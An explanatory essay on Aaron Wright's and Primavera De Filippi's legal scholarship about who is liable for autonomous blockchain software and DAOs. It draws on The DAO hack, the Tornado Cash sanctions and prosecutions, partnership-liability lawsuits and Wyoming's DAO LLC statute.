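# Aaron Wright on liability and legal status for autonomous software and AI agents

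## Who Aaron Wright is and what he means by autonomous software

Aaron Wright is an American law professor and company founder who writes about the legal treatment of software that runs on a blockchain, a record that many computers share and none can change alone. Some of this software holds money and pays it out without anyone's approval. Since 2015 Wright has examined who should be legally responsible when such a program does harm and nobody can stop it, mostly with Primavera De Filippi, a researcher at the French national research centre CNRS and at Harvard. He later wrote alone about how the law might recognise organisations built from such programs. Similar questions now arise about AI agents, which are AI systems that pursue a goal by taking actions themselves, such as buying, contracting or running code.

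Wright came to the subject through programming, which he did for money as a student in Massachusetts, according to *A Leader in the Technology Law Field Tackles a New Frontier*, a profile in YU News. He earned his law degree in 2005 from the Benjamin N. Cardozo School of Law in New York and later taught there, founding a clinic for technology start-ups and co-directing the school's Blockchain Project. He also had some part in launching Ethereum, the blockchain on which most of the events below take place. In 2018 he urged a committee of the US House of Representatives to set up a National Blockchain Commission to guard against bad actors and help the technology grow, according to *Wright Testifies to Congress on Blockchain, Publishes Book* in YU News. Most of his writing expresses both worry and enthusiasm about the technology.

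His current post is somewhat uncertain. SALT's undated biography, *Aaron Wright*, describes him as a Cardozo professor "currently on leave" and chief executive of Tribute Labs. Rutgers Law School's *Fintech Collaboratory Meeting with Aaron Wright* (November 2024) gave him both titles. Cardozo Law's *Faculty Directory* did not list him among the full-time professors in March 2026, but it had also omitted him in May 2024, before the Rutgers event, so his absence may simply reflect his leave.

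Wright founded the company in 2017, Cardozo Law reports, to advise businesses on embedding legal contracts in a blockchain. It first traded as OpenLaw, and as Tribute Labs it sets up and supports decentralized autonomous organizations (DAOs), which keep their rules and funds in programs on a blockchain. The best known are The LAO, which invests in start-ups, and Flamingo, which buys digital art. SquiggleDAO Podcast's *S2E3* puts the amount these DAOs have raised at nearly 90,000 ether, Ethereum's currency. Wright therefore has a business interest in the legal recognition of DAOs, which he has also argued for as a scholar. That interest is relevant to weighing his arguments, though it does not make them wrong. In *The Rise of Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (2021), he cites The LAO as an example of a DAO that does ordinary commercial work and as one of the newer ventures that try to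 comply with existing law. His author's note lists his Cardozo posts but does not mention the company.

### A program that rents out storage

Suppose a programmer writes a program called Depot, which rents out spare disk space belonging to strangers around the world. A customer sends Depot a month's fee in ether, and encrypted copies of the customer's file go to several of these strangers, the hosts. Each host must periodically send Depot a short mathematical proof that it still has the file. If the proof checks out, Depot pays the host and keeps a small margin.

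Depot's money and instructions are stored on the blockchain, a record that thousands of computers each hold in full. The computers compete or take turns to add the next batch of entries, for which they earn fees, and the others accept a batch only if it follows the shared rules. If someone alters an entry on one computer, that copy no longer matches the rest. In his slides *Blockchains, Smart Contracts, and OpenLaw* (2018), Wright describes the result as a "persistent record of who owns what at what time".

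Depot is a smart contract, a program stored on a blockchain that carries out its instructions, such as payments, without anyone having to approve each step. A smart contract is not necessarily a legal contract. In his slides, Wright describes blockchains as keeping track of assets and smart contracts as moving them. Every computer in the network runs Depot's code and checks the outcome against the others, so Depot will keep collecting fees even if the programmer's own laptop is destroyed.

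But Ethereum charges a fee for each step of computation, and a smart contract there runs only when somebody sends it a transaction. So Depot pays for its computing indirectly, using part of its margin to pay a small bounty to whoever triggers the monthly round of payments.

Depot becomes a DAO once it also organises people. The programmer might give customers and hosts tokens that let them vote on the fee, how to spend the margin, or whether to replace the code. Members could join from anywhere with a few clicks and never learn one another's names. DAOs already existed when Wright wrote his essay, which put the assets they managed at over $500 million in September 2020.

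### Two conditions for autonomy

Wright and De Filippi's *Decentralized Blockchain Technology and the Rise of Lex Cryptographia* (2015), the paper that began their collaboration, sets two conditions that Depot would have to meet to be autonomous. The software must be autonomous in the narrow sense that, after its release, it neither needs its creators nor follows their instructions. It must also be self-sufficient, earning what it needs to keep running.

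Software can need little from its creator and still heed her, meaning that she can control it. A website on a rented server may run for months without its author, but she can still log in and delete it. Depot is outside its programmer's control only if she left herself no way back in, such as an administrator's key that can freeze payments or replace the code. Many smart contracts have such a key, so they fail the first condition even if their makers call them decentralised.

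Self-sufficiency removes another way to shut a program down. If the programmer paid Depot's bills, she could end it by not paying, and a court could end it by freezing her bank account. But Depot pays its bills from its own fees. A judge can order her to shut it down and even jail her for refusing, but Depot will keep running because she has no way to stop it. Depot is self-sufficient only while it has enough customers. If they leave, it earns no margin, the bounties stop, and the code sits idle on the blockchain. So even a self-sufficient program depends on a changing group of people, though not on its maker.

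A program can meet both conditions without any intelligence. Depot applies fixed rules to whatever it receives, without learning or weighing options. In this literature, "autonomous" refers to who can control a program. Readers who come from AI can easily miss this, because there the word usually suggests a system that makes its own choices.

The paper's title includes the term lex cryptographia, which Wright and De Filippi define as rules administered by smart contracts and DAOs instead of courts and officials. They expected such rules to become more widespread. Wright later described lex cryptographia as "order without law" in a BREAKER interview, *The Authors of "Blockchain and the Law"* (2018), but he was not simply recommending it. The book he was promoting, De Filippi and Wright's *Blockchain and the Law* (2018), welcomes the technology's possibilities but argues that cutting out middlemen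 also removes the parties through whom governments usually regulate. Roberts's review in Fortune (2018) highlights the book's warning that rule by code alone might eventually displace the rule of law if governments provide no safeguards.

### Participatory and algorithmic DAOs

By 2021 most working DAOs looked rather different from the program described in the 2015 paper, and Wright divided DAOs into two kinds. In a participatory DAO, such as the version of Depot with voting tokens, the members vote on what it does and can often change its code. An algorithmic DAO, such as the version of Depot that simply runs, leaves everything to the code. Wright adds in a footnote that only the algorithmic DAO is "truly autonomous", because it can technically operate without ongoing human decisions.

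In a neighbouring footnote, Wright mentions that he used to call participatory DAOs "decentralized organizations", without the "autonomous", so the meaning of "DAO" widened between his early and late work. The puzzle about software that nobody controls concerns algorithmic DAOs. Participatory DAOs, which he called "perhaps the most significant" kind in 2021 and which his company sets up, have members who make decisions. The two kinds are easy to confuse because both are called DAOs, but an argument about one does not automatically apply to the other.

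Wright prefers member control to pure code for a practical reason. Smart contracts are hard to change after release, which can make it difficult to correct a mistake or meet a new legal requirement. Voting members can adjust the settings or replace the program. But they have to keep paying attention and inform themselves, and many won't. Wright concedes that this friction may "hobble" such organisations, and it is why some technologists prefer control by algorithm.

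De Filippi is more sceptical of full autonomy. In the BREAKER interview she placed the fully autonomous organisation at the far end of a spectrum and found it difficult to imagine one that needed no human influence on its decisions. Hassan and De Filippi (2021) later reported in *Decentralized Autonomous Organization* that the field had not settled what "autonomous" means. On a strong reading, a DAO must run with no human intervention. On a weaker one, it may need its members but must not depend on the whims of a small group. They also report that "DAO" now usually refers to organisations built on top of a blockchain. Wright's algorithmic category is modelled on Bitcoin and Ethereum, which are blockchains themselves, so his clearest examples of true autonomy would not count as DAOs under that usage.

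### The DAO of 2016

The best test of "no one controls it" was an early one, a smart contract that a group of developers released on Ethereum in 2016 under the confusing name The DAO. It was meant to be a venture capital fund without managers. Anyone could buy tokens with ether. Developers who wanted funding submitted proposals, a handful of people known as Curators screened them, and the token holders voted. If enough tokens backed a project, the code sent the money, and The DAO was to receive a share of any income. Hassan and De Filippi count some 11,000 investors. Wright says The DAO raised over $150 million, while *Distributed Governance*, a law review article, puts the sum at more than $168 million. The difference probably reflects changes in ether's price.

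The function that let members leave with their share had a flaw. It sent the ether before updating the member's balance. In June 2016 someone used a program that called the function again each time ether arrived. Because the balance had not yet changed, The DAO kept paying until about 3.6 million ether was gone, close to a third of the fund. Anyone could watch this happen, but the token holders' voting procedure was far too slow to stop it, and the developers had no way to shut the code off. Up to this point The DAO behaved much as the 2015 paper would lead one to expect.

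The DAO's rules locked the stolen ether in place for several weeks, which gave Ethereum's developers time to write a new version of the Ethereum software. It contained a one-off exception that moved the money to a contract from which token holders could reclaim it. In July most of the people who ran Ethereum's computers adopted the new version, a change known as a fork. A minority refused on principle and kept using the old record, in which the theft was not reversed, under the name Ethereum Classic.

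Users acting together did intervene, but they can't always do so. The DAO held roughly a seventh of all the ether in existence, which gave nearly everyone on the network a stake in the rescue. If Depot lost the files of a few hundred customers, thousands of strangers probably wouldn't rewrite Ethereum for them. Wright describes a more modest remedy for algorithmic DAOs, in which users copy the faulty program, correct it, and hope that others switch to the new version, so that agreement comes about "through simple use". That would protect future customers, but the old Depot would keep its funds and its flaw, and the copy would not help anyone it had already harmed.

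Another option is to put pressure on the "miners", who add entries to Bitcoin and Ethereum. Wright told BREAKER that so few miners now did most of this work that they had in effect become "an identifiable intermediary". De Filippi added that a government could order the miners on its territory to ignore transactions from a particular program. Ethereum has since replaced miners with validators, who put up ether as a deposit, but they too decide which transactions to include. The evidence supports a weaker claim than the slogan: usually no single person can stop such a program, but many people acting together sometimes can, though few victims could persuade them to do so.

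### The legal terms

If a bug in Depot exposed a clinic's patient records, the clinic would want to sue, probably in tort, the body of law that lets people recover money for wrongful harm even if they had no contract with whoever caused it. The most common tort is negligence, a failure to take reasonable care. But tort law needs a defendant, which makes it difficult to apply to a program nobody controls.

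A defendant has to be a legal person: a human being or an entity that can own property, make contracts, sue and be sued in its own name. A company is a legal person even without a body, but having money does not make Depot one. Hassan and De Filippi describe a debate over whether a DAO could be a legal person because it is in fact separate from the people who operate it, or only once the law recognizes it as one. They report that the common understanding in 2021 was that autonomy and legal personhood are incompatible, since personhood requires an identified actor responsible for what the entity does.

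In the United States, people who carry on a business together for profit form a general partnership by default, even if they file no papers and don't intend to form one. Each partner is personally liable for the firm's debts. Wright thinks American law would likely treat a profit-seeking DAO this way if it isn't recognized as a legal entity. If a customer held a few voting tokens in Depot, the clinic might then be able to pursue her savings for its whole loss, not just for the value of her tokens.

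Corporations and limited liability companies exist largely to prevent that. Their owners have limited liability, which means they can lose what they put in but not their other assets. A DAO's members have no such protection unless the DAO adopts a legal form that provides it, and Wright expects investors with a lot to lose to stay away until it does.

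## Who is liable when no one controls the software

Suppose a mistake in Depot's code publishes the key to the clinic's encrypted files. Strangers download the patient records, and the clinic spends $2 million notifying patients and settling their claims. The clinic was the obvious defendant for the patients, since it chose to trust Depot. The clinic now wants to recover its money from whoever is responsible for the mistake. It also wants the mistake fixed, because it will expose the next customer's files too.

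In their 2015 paper, Wright and De Filippi considered three possible defendants in cases like this: the software's creators, its users and the DAO itself. They found a legal basis for suing each one and an objection to doing so.

### Creators, users and the DAO

The clinic could sue the creators under product liability law, which makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective goods, often even if they were careful. How far American law treats software as a product is disputed. Wright and De Filippi think creators could be liable for damage they could have foreseen. The clinic has a decent case, since leaked keys are among the first things a competent tester of a storage program would look for. Foreseeability would be harder to show if the leak came from an odd interaction between Depot and a program someone else wrote years later.

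Their objection is that the creators may be anonymous or may number in the thousands. Depot's programmer might have published it under a pseudonym. Or 3,000 volunteers might have contributed to the code, most making small changes unrelated to keys, and the clinic would have to work out whose change caused the leak. But this objection is serious only for some programs, since autonomous software need not have anonymous creators or thousands of them. Many programmers sign their work, shared projects usually record who wrote each line, and investigators sometimes unmask a pseudonym.

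Users might be vicariously liable, which means being responsible for someone else's wrong because of their relationship to that person. An employer pays for a delivery driver's careless crash because it directs the driver and profits from the work. Wright and De Filippi think similar reasoning could apply to users who have some control over a DAO and benefit from it, but they consider it unjust to hold users liable for harm they could not foresee. A student who rents 50 gigabytes of storage to Depot earns a little money, but has no say in how it handles keys and probably couldn't read the code. The comparison with employers is also weak for an algorithmic DAO, because its users can't retrain or dismiss the software. Members who vote have more control, and their liability depends heavily on the DAO's legal form.

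That leaves Depot itself, which caused the harm and may have accumulated, say, $3 million in ether. A claimant who wins in court and doesn't get paid can usually have officials seize the defendant's goods or make its bank hand over the money. Depot has no bank, and its ether moves only under the conditions in its code. There is also no one to obey an order to stop leaking keys. Wright and De Filippi conclude that no court could collect from such a DAO, or stop it, unless its code allowed that. The programmer could have included a function that freezes Depot or pays out when it receives a message signed with a court's key. But she would have had to add it before release, and a programmer who hoped to put Depot out of the law's reach would leave it out.

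These obstacles call for different remedies. If the clinic can't find the creators, better ways of tracing programmers would help. The clinic can find plenty of users, but most of them don't deserve to pay, and better tracing wouldn't change that. Depot is easy to identify and holding it liable would be mostly fair, but a judgment against it has no effect. If a legislature made Depot a legal person, the clinic could sue it by name and win, but the $3 million would stay where it was. In their 2018 book, De Filippi and Wright counted the lack of legal personhood among the difficulties with DAOs, but acknowledged that even if the law could hold a DAO liable, its code might continue the illegal activity with nobody able to prevent it. Personhood would help the clinic only if it came with something a court can act on, such as a manager, a bank account or an insurance policy.

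### Regulating what surrounds the software

Despite these objections, Wright and De Filippi called the blockchain "regulatable", but thought the law might have to work through code, markets and social norms as well as through orders to a responsible party. The idea comes from Lawrence Lessig, an American law professor who argued in the 1990s that all three constrain people's behaviour alongside the law, and that code is often the strongest constraint on the internet.

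In their 2018 book, De Filippi and Wright described what this might involve. Governments could require developers to build in certain functions, including backdoors, which are hidden or reserved ways into a program. Governments could also certify code or write some of it themselves, and buy and sell a cryptocurrency to change the price of the services it pays for. They could also try to influence the norms and procedures that a blockchain's developers use to make decisions.

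Of these, only required code would get the clinic its money, and only if the requirement existed before Depot did and the programmer complied. But a court's key to Depot's funds would be well worth stealing, and a thief who had it could empty Depot in one transaction. Buying and selling ether seems much less precise, since it would change costs for every program on Ethereum to discourage one.

Wright and De Filippi also foresaw that governments might turn to coercion. In 2015 they listed measures against internet service providers, search engines and other intermediaries, developers and users, and hardware makers. In Depot's case, a government might tell providers to block Ethereum traffic and search engines to hide any site that links to Depot. It might prosecute people for writing or using such programs, or even require manufacturers to sell computers that cannot run them. Wright and De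 Filippi opposed this approach, arguing in their book that overzealous regulation could stifle innovation in open networks, software and markets. Their concern has some merit, because most of these measures would affect far more than their target. Blocking Ethereum to stop Depot, for example, would also block thousands of programs that have harmed nobody.

The book also lists cryptocurrency exchanges, where people swap ether for ordinary money, and miners as possible targets. Exchanges look especially useful to a regulator because Depot's hosts presumably want to spend what they earn, even though Depot itself never needs dollars. If exchanges refused ether that came from Depot, many hosts would leave, and Depot would soon have no storage to sell. In his BREAKER interview, Wright compared miners with internet service providers because both handle data regardless of what it is for. A government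 could also order miners to ignore Depot, as De Filippi suggested. Either measure might put Depot out of business without anyone controlling it, but neither would compensate the clinic.

### The Amsterdam critique and De Filippi's later view

Four legal scholars at the University of Amsterdam, including Quintais and Bodó, thought these proposals undermined the rest of the book. In *Blockchain and the Law: A Critical Evaluation* (2019), they found the account of how states could regulate blockchains detailed and convincing. But the earlier chapters had presented the technology as difficult or even impossible to regulate, and much of its supposed appeal depended on that. The charge of contradiction seems only partly fair, since a regulator can still drive away Depot's hosts even though a judge may be unable to switch it off. But software that no one can switch off does sound less formidable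 if a state can deprive it of hosts.

Quintais and colleagues also denied that the problem was new. Lawyers had argued for years about file-sharing networks that had no central operator, and about Tor, a network that hides who is communicating with whom. The book made little use of those debates. Quintais and colleagues criticized it for portraying regulation as a threat to innovation, a view they considered very American. Innovators often depend on what regulation provides, such as legal certainty, secure property rights and enforceable contracts. That dependence weakens the case against coercive measures in general, but not the complaint that a particular measure is too broad.

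Their most important criticism on liability is that De Filippi and Wright, in discussing autonomous devices, turn to legal personhood before examining the people behind the technology and what those people might be liable for. The book also does not work through which country's law applies, which court has jurisdiction, or what each participant owes the others by contract or statute. These questions would occupy the clinic's lawyers for months if the programmer lived in Portugal, the clinic was in Ohio and the hosts were spread over forty countries. The 2015 paper had at least considered creators and users separately, but in only about three pages.

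Quintais and colleagues also asked who would have a stake in setting up an organisation beyond human control. The same question applies to Depot's programmer. It is hard to see why she would build Depot for nothing, except from conviction. If she does get something, such as a share of the fees, the clinic can trace the payments and has a better argument for making her pay.

De Filippi has since developed a position separately from Wright. With Morshed Mannan and Wessel Reijers, she has explored the idea that blockchains are "alegal", meaning that they supposedly operate outside the law's reach. Their *Blockchain Technology and the Rule of Code* (2024) distinguishes rule by code from the rule of code. The owner of an ordinary online platform rules by code, because the owner can change the rules and is not bound by them. Under the rule of code on a public blockchain, the rules bind their makers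 like everyone else. De Filippi, Mannan and Reijers see the rule of code as a separate legal order that coexists with the state's and to some extent competes with it.

They describe two ways for lawmakers to respond. Under "regulation by code", the state places duties and liabilities on the operators of blockchain networks, much as it has with internet companies. Under "regulation via governance", which they think suits the technology better, the state uses legal pressure to influence the norms of the communities that run these systems. De Filippi was already leaning this way in 2018, when she told BREAKER that systems that outsiders can hardly regulate need internal ways to evolve and comply with norms. This offers the clinic rather little, because a community with better norms might build a safer successor to Depot but would have no obligation to compensate Depot's victims. The rescue of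 The DAO's investors in 2016, for example, was voluntary.

### Tornado Cash

The best real test so far is Tornado Cash, a set of smart contracts that developers including Roman Storm, Roman Semenov and Alexey Pertsev put on Ethereum in 2019. It is a mixer, a tool for hiding where cryptocurrency came from. A user deposits a fixed sum, say 100 ether, in a pool with other people's deposits and receives a secret key. Anyone with the key can later withdraw 100 ether to a different address. The link between the two addresses is obvious if only one person uses the pool, but very hard to trace if thousands do.

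At first Tornado Cash's developers could change the pools' code. In 2020 they gave up that power in a ceremony with more than 1,100 participants, which made at least twenty of the contracts permanently unchangeable. They also announced a DAO, whose members hold a token called TORN and can vote on some optional features but can't change the pools. One such feature is a register of relayers, middlemen who pay Ethereum's fees on a user's behalf so that the payment doesn't identify the user. Relayers pay a charge on most transactions, which goes to TORN holders who have locked up their tokens for voting.

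Some users of Tornado Cash had legitimate reasons for wanting privacy. One had donated to Ukraine's war effort and feared retaliation from Russian hackers. But North Korean hackers also used the service to launder stolen money, and in August 2022 the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), which runs American sanctions, prohibited dealings with it. Six users sued, but the trial court sided with the Treasury. It compared Tornado Cash's pools to a vending machine, which is a standing offer to anyone who puts money in.

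A federal appeals court reversed that decision in November 2024. The 1977 statute at issue lets the president block property in which a foreigner has an interest. Judge Don Willett (2024), in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*, reasoned that property is something a person can own, and that nobody can own code that nobody can alter, remove or keep others from using. The pools were not contracts either, because a contract needs at least two parties and the other side was only software. Unlike the owner of a vending machine, who can unplug it, the developers could not shut off the pools, even to keep North Korea out.

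The facts in Willett's opinion strongly support what Wright and De Filippi had said about enforcement. The pools worked throughout the sanctions, and the North Korean hackers could still withdraw their money. The sanctions mainly restrained people who were willing to obey them, such as the six who sued. Tornado Cash's website went down, but as De Filippi and colleagues point out, users could still reach the contracts, and anyone could build a new website for them. Willett acknowledged the danger of leaving such technology outside the sanctions power but said that updating the statute was up to Congress. Congress could give the Treasury power to punish more people for using the pools, but it could not give the Treasury a way to switch them off.

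The ruling is narrower as law, since it interprets one sanctions statute and doesn't decide who must pay for harm. It also leaves open whether Tornado Cash, with its DAO, is an "entity" that the government could sanction. Still, the reasoning suggests how a court might treat Depot. If no one can change Depot's code, the clinic may have no contract with anyone, and so could not sue for breach of contract if its tort claim failed. If the programmer kept an administrator's key, Depot looks much more like the vending machine, and she looks like its owner. The ruling also gives developers an incentive to throw away the key, which takes the code out of the Treasury's reach but removes the only means of repairing it.

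The Treasury lifted the sanctions on March 21, 2025, according to its *Notice* (2025) to the trial court. It cited "novel legal and policy issues", as the law firm Steptoe's *Weekly Sanctions Update* (2025) records. It conceded little on the law. In a court filing that month, it stressed that the appeals court had ruled only on unchangeable contracts and had not decided the "entity" question, according to *A Whirlwind of Change* by the law firm Paul Hastings. Semenov stayed on the sanctions list, as the advocacy group DeFi Education Fund noted in *Treasury Department Officially Delists Sanctions on Tornado Cash*.

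The government had more success against the people involved. Reed Smith's *The Fifth Circuit Limits OFAC's Ability to Sanction Crypto Transactions* observes that the appeals ruling left prosecutors' powers largely untouched. Dutch authorities arrested Pertsev in 2022, and American prosecutors charged Storm and Semenov the following year. In August 2025 a jury in New York convicted Storm of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, but could not agree on the more serious charges of conspiring to launder money and to violate sanctions.

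Wright and De Filippi's worry about finding the creators did not apply here, since the developers were publicly known. Giving up control of the pools did not protect Storm from prosecution, and the developers had kept building tools around the pools after 2020. A criminal conviction does not establish a duty to compensate victims, and the jury's split verdict doesn't settle how far a developer is responsible for what strangers do with code he can no longer change. But the case suggests that the 2015 paper was too pessimistic about whether the law could reach creators, at least those who stay involved and hope to profit.

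Its pessimism about stopping the software was justified. In November 2026, fifteen months after the verdict, Barrington (2026) reported in *A Hacker Who Stole $270 Million Is Moving It Into Tornado Cash* that the thief had begun sending tens of millions of dollars through the mixer.

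## Giving a DAO a recognised legal form

Wright's 2021 essay is mostly about DAOs whose members control them. When such a DAO does harm, the victim can sue the members, and Wright worries about how much they could lose. He wants states to adapt existing legal entities, chiefly the limited liability company (LLC), so that DAOs can use them. He also favours giving members the power to repair the code.

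### Who pays the other $4 million

Suppose forty people pool their ether in a DAO that leases drones to deliver takeaway meals. They vote on routes and spending and split the profit. A drone falls on a cyclist, and a court awards her $5 million. The DAO holds $1 million and has no insurance.

If the DAO is a general partnership, the cyclist takes the $1 million and can then pursue the members for the remaining $4 million. An even split would cost each of them $100,000. But partners are usually jointly and severally liable, so she can collect the whole sum from any one of them. Because most of the members use pseudonyms, she will probably pursue the dentist who voted under her own name and owns a house. The dentist can then demand $100,000 from each of the other thirty-nine members she can find.

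If the DAO is an LLC, the cyclist still gets only $1 million. The members lose what they put in, and the dentist keeps her house. A member who flew the drone carelessly would still be liable for his own carelessness, and a court might disregard the LLC if it was a sham. Otherwise, the LLC shifts $4 million of loss from the members to the cyclist without reducing the total.

Wright expects courts to call such a DAO a partnership, but in a footnote he describes the label as "an awkward fit", citing the law professor Carla Reyes. It fits poorly because a new partner needs every existing partner's consent, unless the partners have agreed otherwise, while DAO tokens pass between strangers in seconds.

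### The partnership premise in court

Three federal cases in California have tested Wright's prediction, and two of them concern the same software. The company bZeroX built a service for trading cryptocurrency with borrowed money, then handed control to token holders, organised first as bZx DAO and later as Ooki DAO. In September 2022 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American derivatives markets, sued Ooki DAO for running an unregistered trading business. The CFTC served the papers through the website's help chat and an online forum, and the judge accepted this method.

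Nobody appeared in court for Ooki DAO, so in June 2023 the court entered a default judgment, with a penalty of $643,542 and an order to take the website down. The judgment is limited authority on partnership, because the court treated the DAO as an unincorporated association, which is a broader category, and ordered the DAO to pay, not its members. But the CFTC had taken the view, in a settlement with the founders, that token holders who voted were personally liable. One of its commissioners objected that this would punish people for taking part.

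*Sarcuni v. bZx DAO* is closer to the cyclist's case, because the plaintiffs were customers suing for negligence. In 2021 a hacker tricked a bZx developer into giving up his keys and took about $55 million. In March 2023 the court refused to dismiss the main claim, finding it plausible that the DAO was a general partnership and that holders of its governance tokens were partners. It dismissed two companies from the case because the plaintiffs had not alleged that either held tokens.

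The third case involves Lido, a service that lets people earn Ethereum's validator rewards without running their own computer. Fenwick's *The Legal Landscape for DAOs* recounts that Andrew Samuels bought Lido's tokens on the secondary market, lost money and sued over the sale of unregistered securities. The company Dolphin CL argued that Lido was "just autonomous software that runs without human management", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Samuels v. Lido DAO* (2025). In November 2024 the court let the case go ahead. According to Winston & Strawn's *DAOs Watch Out* (2024), the court held that Samuels had sufficiently alleged a partnership under California law and that some of Lido's institutional investors might be liable as partners.

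The judge dismissed one investor, Robot Ventures, from the case because Samuels alleged only that it bought some tokens, while he accused the others of taking part in governance, JD Supra's *The “DAO Jungle” Chronicles* explains. *Sarcuni* relied on holding governance tokens and *Samuels* on using them, so it remains unsettled whether someone who holds tokens but doesn't use them to take part in governance is a partner. Both rulings came at a stage when judges must assume the plaintiffs' facts are true. *Decentralized Autonomous Organization (DAO) Treated as General Partnership for Liability Purposes*, on Eric Goldman's blog, warns that Samuels's case may still fail. It adds that someone who buys tokens on the open market could become liable for old debts, potentially without limit, and that properly forming a legal entity would have prevented this.

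Wright's prediction has held up fairly well, though no court here has made a token holder pay a DAO's debts after a trial. The rulings also give members an awkward incentive not to vote, since the dentist would have been safer if she had bought her tokens and never voted.

### What code can replace

Wright's case for giving DAOs a better legal form starts from the flexibility of American business law. Most of its rules are defaults, which apply only if a firm's owners haven't agreed on something else. Wright attributes this partly to competition between states for company registrations. New Jersey led until it tightened its statute in 1913, and Delaware overtook it by keeping its own statute loose. In 2004 Delaware expressly allowed LLCs to drop even fiduciary duties, the duties of loyalty and care that managers owe to a business and its owners.

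This rests on contractarian theory, which treats a company as a bundle of contracts between the people who supply its money and labour, and a company statute as a standard form that saves them from drafting their own. Under this theory, people who want different terms should be free to write them, at least if nobody outside the firm is harmed. A DAO's members do this when they put their voting and payment rules in code, so Wright sees DAOs as a continuation of American business law.

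Wright argues that a DAO can have reasons to form a legal entity even if a company statute is only a standard form and the DAO has already written its own terms. He points to single-owner companies. The owner has nobody to agree voting rules with, but people often form these companies because they want limited liability, assets kept separate from their own, and the convenience of suing in the company's name. He takes seriously the objection that a DAO with its own terms seems not to need the state, and notes that some token-funded ventures never formed an entity.

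Code can imitate some of this. It can require several members to approve each payment, so that no member can take the treasury alone. But it governs only the assets that people have put under its control, so it can't protect the dentist's house. A contract would help a little more, since a restaurant that hires the drones could agree to claim only against the DAO's funds. The cyclist made no such agreement, so only the law can prevent her from claiming the house. Businesses that deal with the DAO also want to know whom they are dealing with and which assets back its promises.

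### Members who can repair the code

An LLC would protect the dentist but would not stop another drone from falling. Wright relies on the members' votes to prevent that. If the routing program keeps sending drones low over a cycle path, the forty members can vote to change it. A judge could also order someone to fix the program, which she could not do with the version of Depot that nobody can alter.

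Wright concedes that voter apathy is the weak point. If the drone DAO requires twenty-one votes to change its software and only fifteen members read the message about the cycle path, the drones keep flying. Even members who pay attention may take weeks to agree. Lowering the threshold or giving three members an emergency switch would speed up the response but hand much of the control back to a few people.

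Wright lists several experiments that might help. One lets members delegate their votes. In conviction voting, a vote gains weight the longer a member backs a proposal. In quadratic voting, members pay for votes at a rising price, so that one vote costs one unit, three votes cost nine and nine cost eighty-one. This lets members express how much they care and makes it expensive for any one member to dominate a vote. Quadratic voting works poorly among pseudonymous strangers, though, because someone who opens nine accounts can cast nine votes for nine units. Wright considers the best design far from settled.

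Voting also makes members look more like partners, as it did for the investors in Lido. His two remedies therefore depend on each other. Members who supervise the code of an unregistered DAO create evidence of partnership that could be used against them, so many would reasonably refuse.

### Good faith and written agreements

Members can also use their votes to cheat one another. If twenty-one of the forty vote to sell the DAO's delivery contracts to their own company for one dollar, the program registers a majority and carries out the sale. Nobody has broken a rule in the code, because the programmer never thought of this.

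Ordinary company law deals with such cases through open-ended duties, which judges apply after the event. Wright thinks DAOs will probably still need these duties, since no one can write rules in advance for everything. Even Delaware, which lets an LLC's owners waive nearly every duty, doesn't let them waive the duty of good faith and fair dealing. He admits that open-ended duties suit DAOs badly, because members often chose code to avoid that kind of judgment.

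Two Delaware judges he cites, Leo Strine and Travis Laster, would go further. After hearing many disputes over companies that had dropped their managers' duties, they argued that the duty of loyalty should be mandatory again in publicly traded LLCs and partnerships, because good faith alone protects investors too weakly. Their warning seems just as relevant to a DAO with thousands of token holders who have never read its code.

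A written agreement could fill some of the gaps, but Wright is wary of it, partly because the text may misdescribe the program. If the text requires "a majority of members" but the code counts tokens, a member with 60 per cent of the tokens would win a vote under the code but might lose it under the text, and a court would have to decide which governs. Wright also objects to the cost, since members who came together through software would need a lawyer. This objection is less persuasive, because a lawyer's fee looks small next to a $4 million debt.

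### From The LAO to Wyoming

The LAO, the investment fund that Wright's company supports, paid for lawyers. It is a Delaware LLC that admits only accredited investors, people whom American law counts as wealthy or experienced enough for risky investments. It needed no new statute, which is consistent with Wright's concession that existing LLC laws arguably already let owners govern themselves through code. Vermont had explicitly allowed this in 2018 by creating the "Blockchain-Based LLC". Wright thought the Vermont law gave such arrangements some legitimacy and a clearer path to limited liability, even if it changed little.

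Wyoming went further, with Wright's direct involvement. In September 2020 he raised the idea of adding a subpart to the state's LLC Act with a legislative committee, according to the Wyoming Legislative Service Office's *Summary of Proceedings* (2020). A first draft, the Wyoming Legislature's *Decentralized autonomous organizations* (2020), soon followed. In a comment at the top, staff explained that Wright had recently provided the language behind it and that they had done only minor formatting. In November, according to the Office's minutes, he presented the bill as a supplement to the LLC Act and told the committee that passing it would confirm Wyoming's innovative position.

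The draft follows his essay closely. Members would owe each other good faith but, unless they chose otherwise, no fiduciary duties. If a smart contract conflicted with the company's articles, its founding document, the smart contract would take precedence. A DAO's registered name would have to contain "DAO", "DAO LLC" or "LAO", though staff later pointed out that few readers would recognise "LAO".

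The draft also recognised "algorithmically-managed" DAOs, which the smart contract itself would manage, but it didn't require that anyone be able to change that contract. The committee's December draft added this requirement, allowing an algorithmically managed DAO to form only if people could update its smart contracts, and the Wyoming Legislature kept it in the 2021 act. The requirement suits Wright's preference for code that members can repair, though someone else may have asked for it. In the December draft, staff also asked whether letting smart contracts override the articles would authorise a program to violate them.

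Wyoming tightened its rules on DAOs in the Wyoming Legislature's *Enrolled Act No. 16, Senate* (2022). The act dropped the separate algorithmic category, so the extent to which members or code manage a DAO can now vary, according to the official summary, *Decentralized autonomous organizations-amendments*. Members must now manage a DAO, either alone or together with smart contracts, and people must be able to update every smart contract it uses. Counsel Stack's *Wyoming § 17-31-109* (2026) shows that both requirements remain in the state statutes. A DAO must also dissolve once no human controls it, according to the text in Counsel Stack's *Wyoming § 17-31-114*.

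The unalterable version of Depot therefore cannot become a Wyoming DAO, and neither could Tornado Cash's permanent pools. Wyoming gives limited liability only to groups of people who can still change the code they use. Read literally, the rule applies to every smart contract a DAO "utilizes", so it could also exclude a DAO that merely trades through somebody else's unchangeable program.

CityDAO formed under the law in July 2021, shortly after it took effect. By June 2022 it had about 6,500 members and $5 million, and it had bought forty acres near Cody, according to its *Testimony before the 2022 Select Committee on Blockchain* (2022). Code alone can't make a DAO a landowner, because the owner in a county's records must be a legal person.

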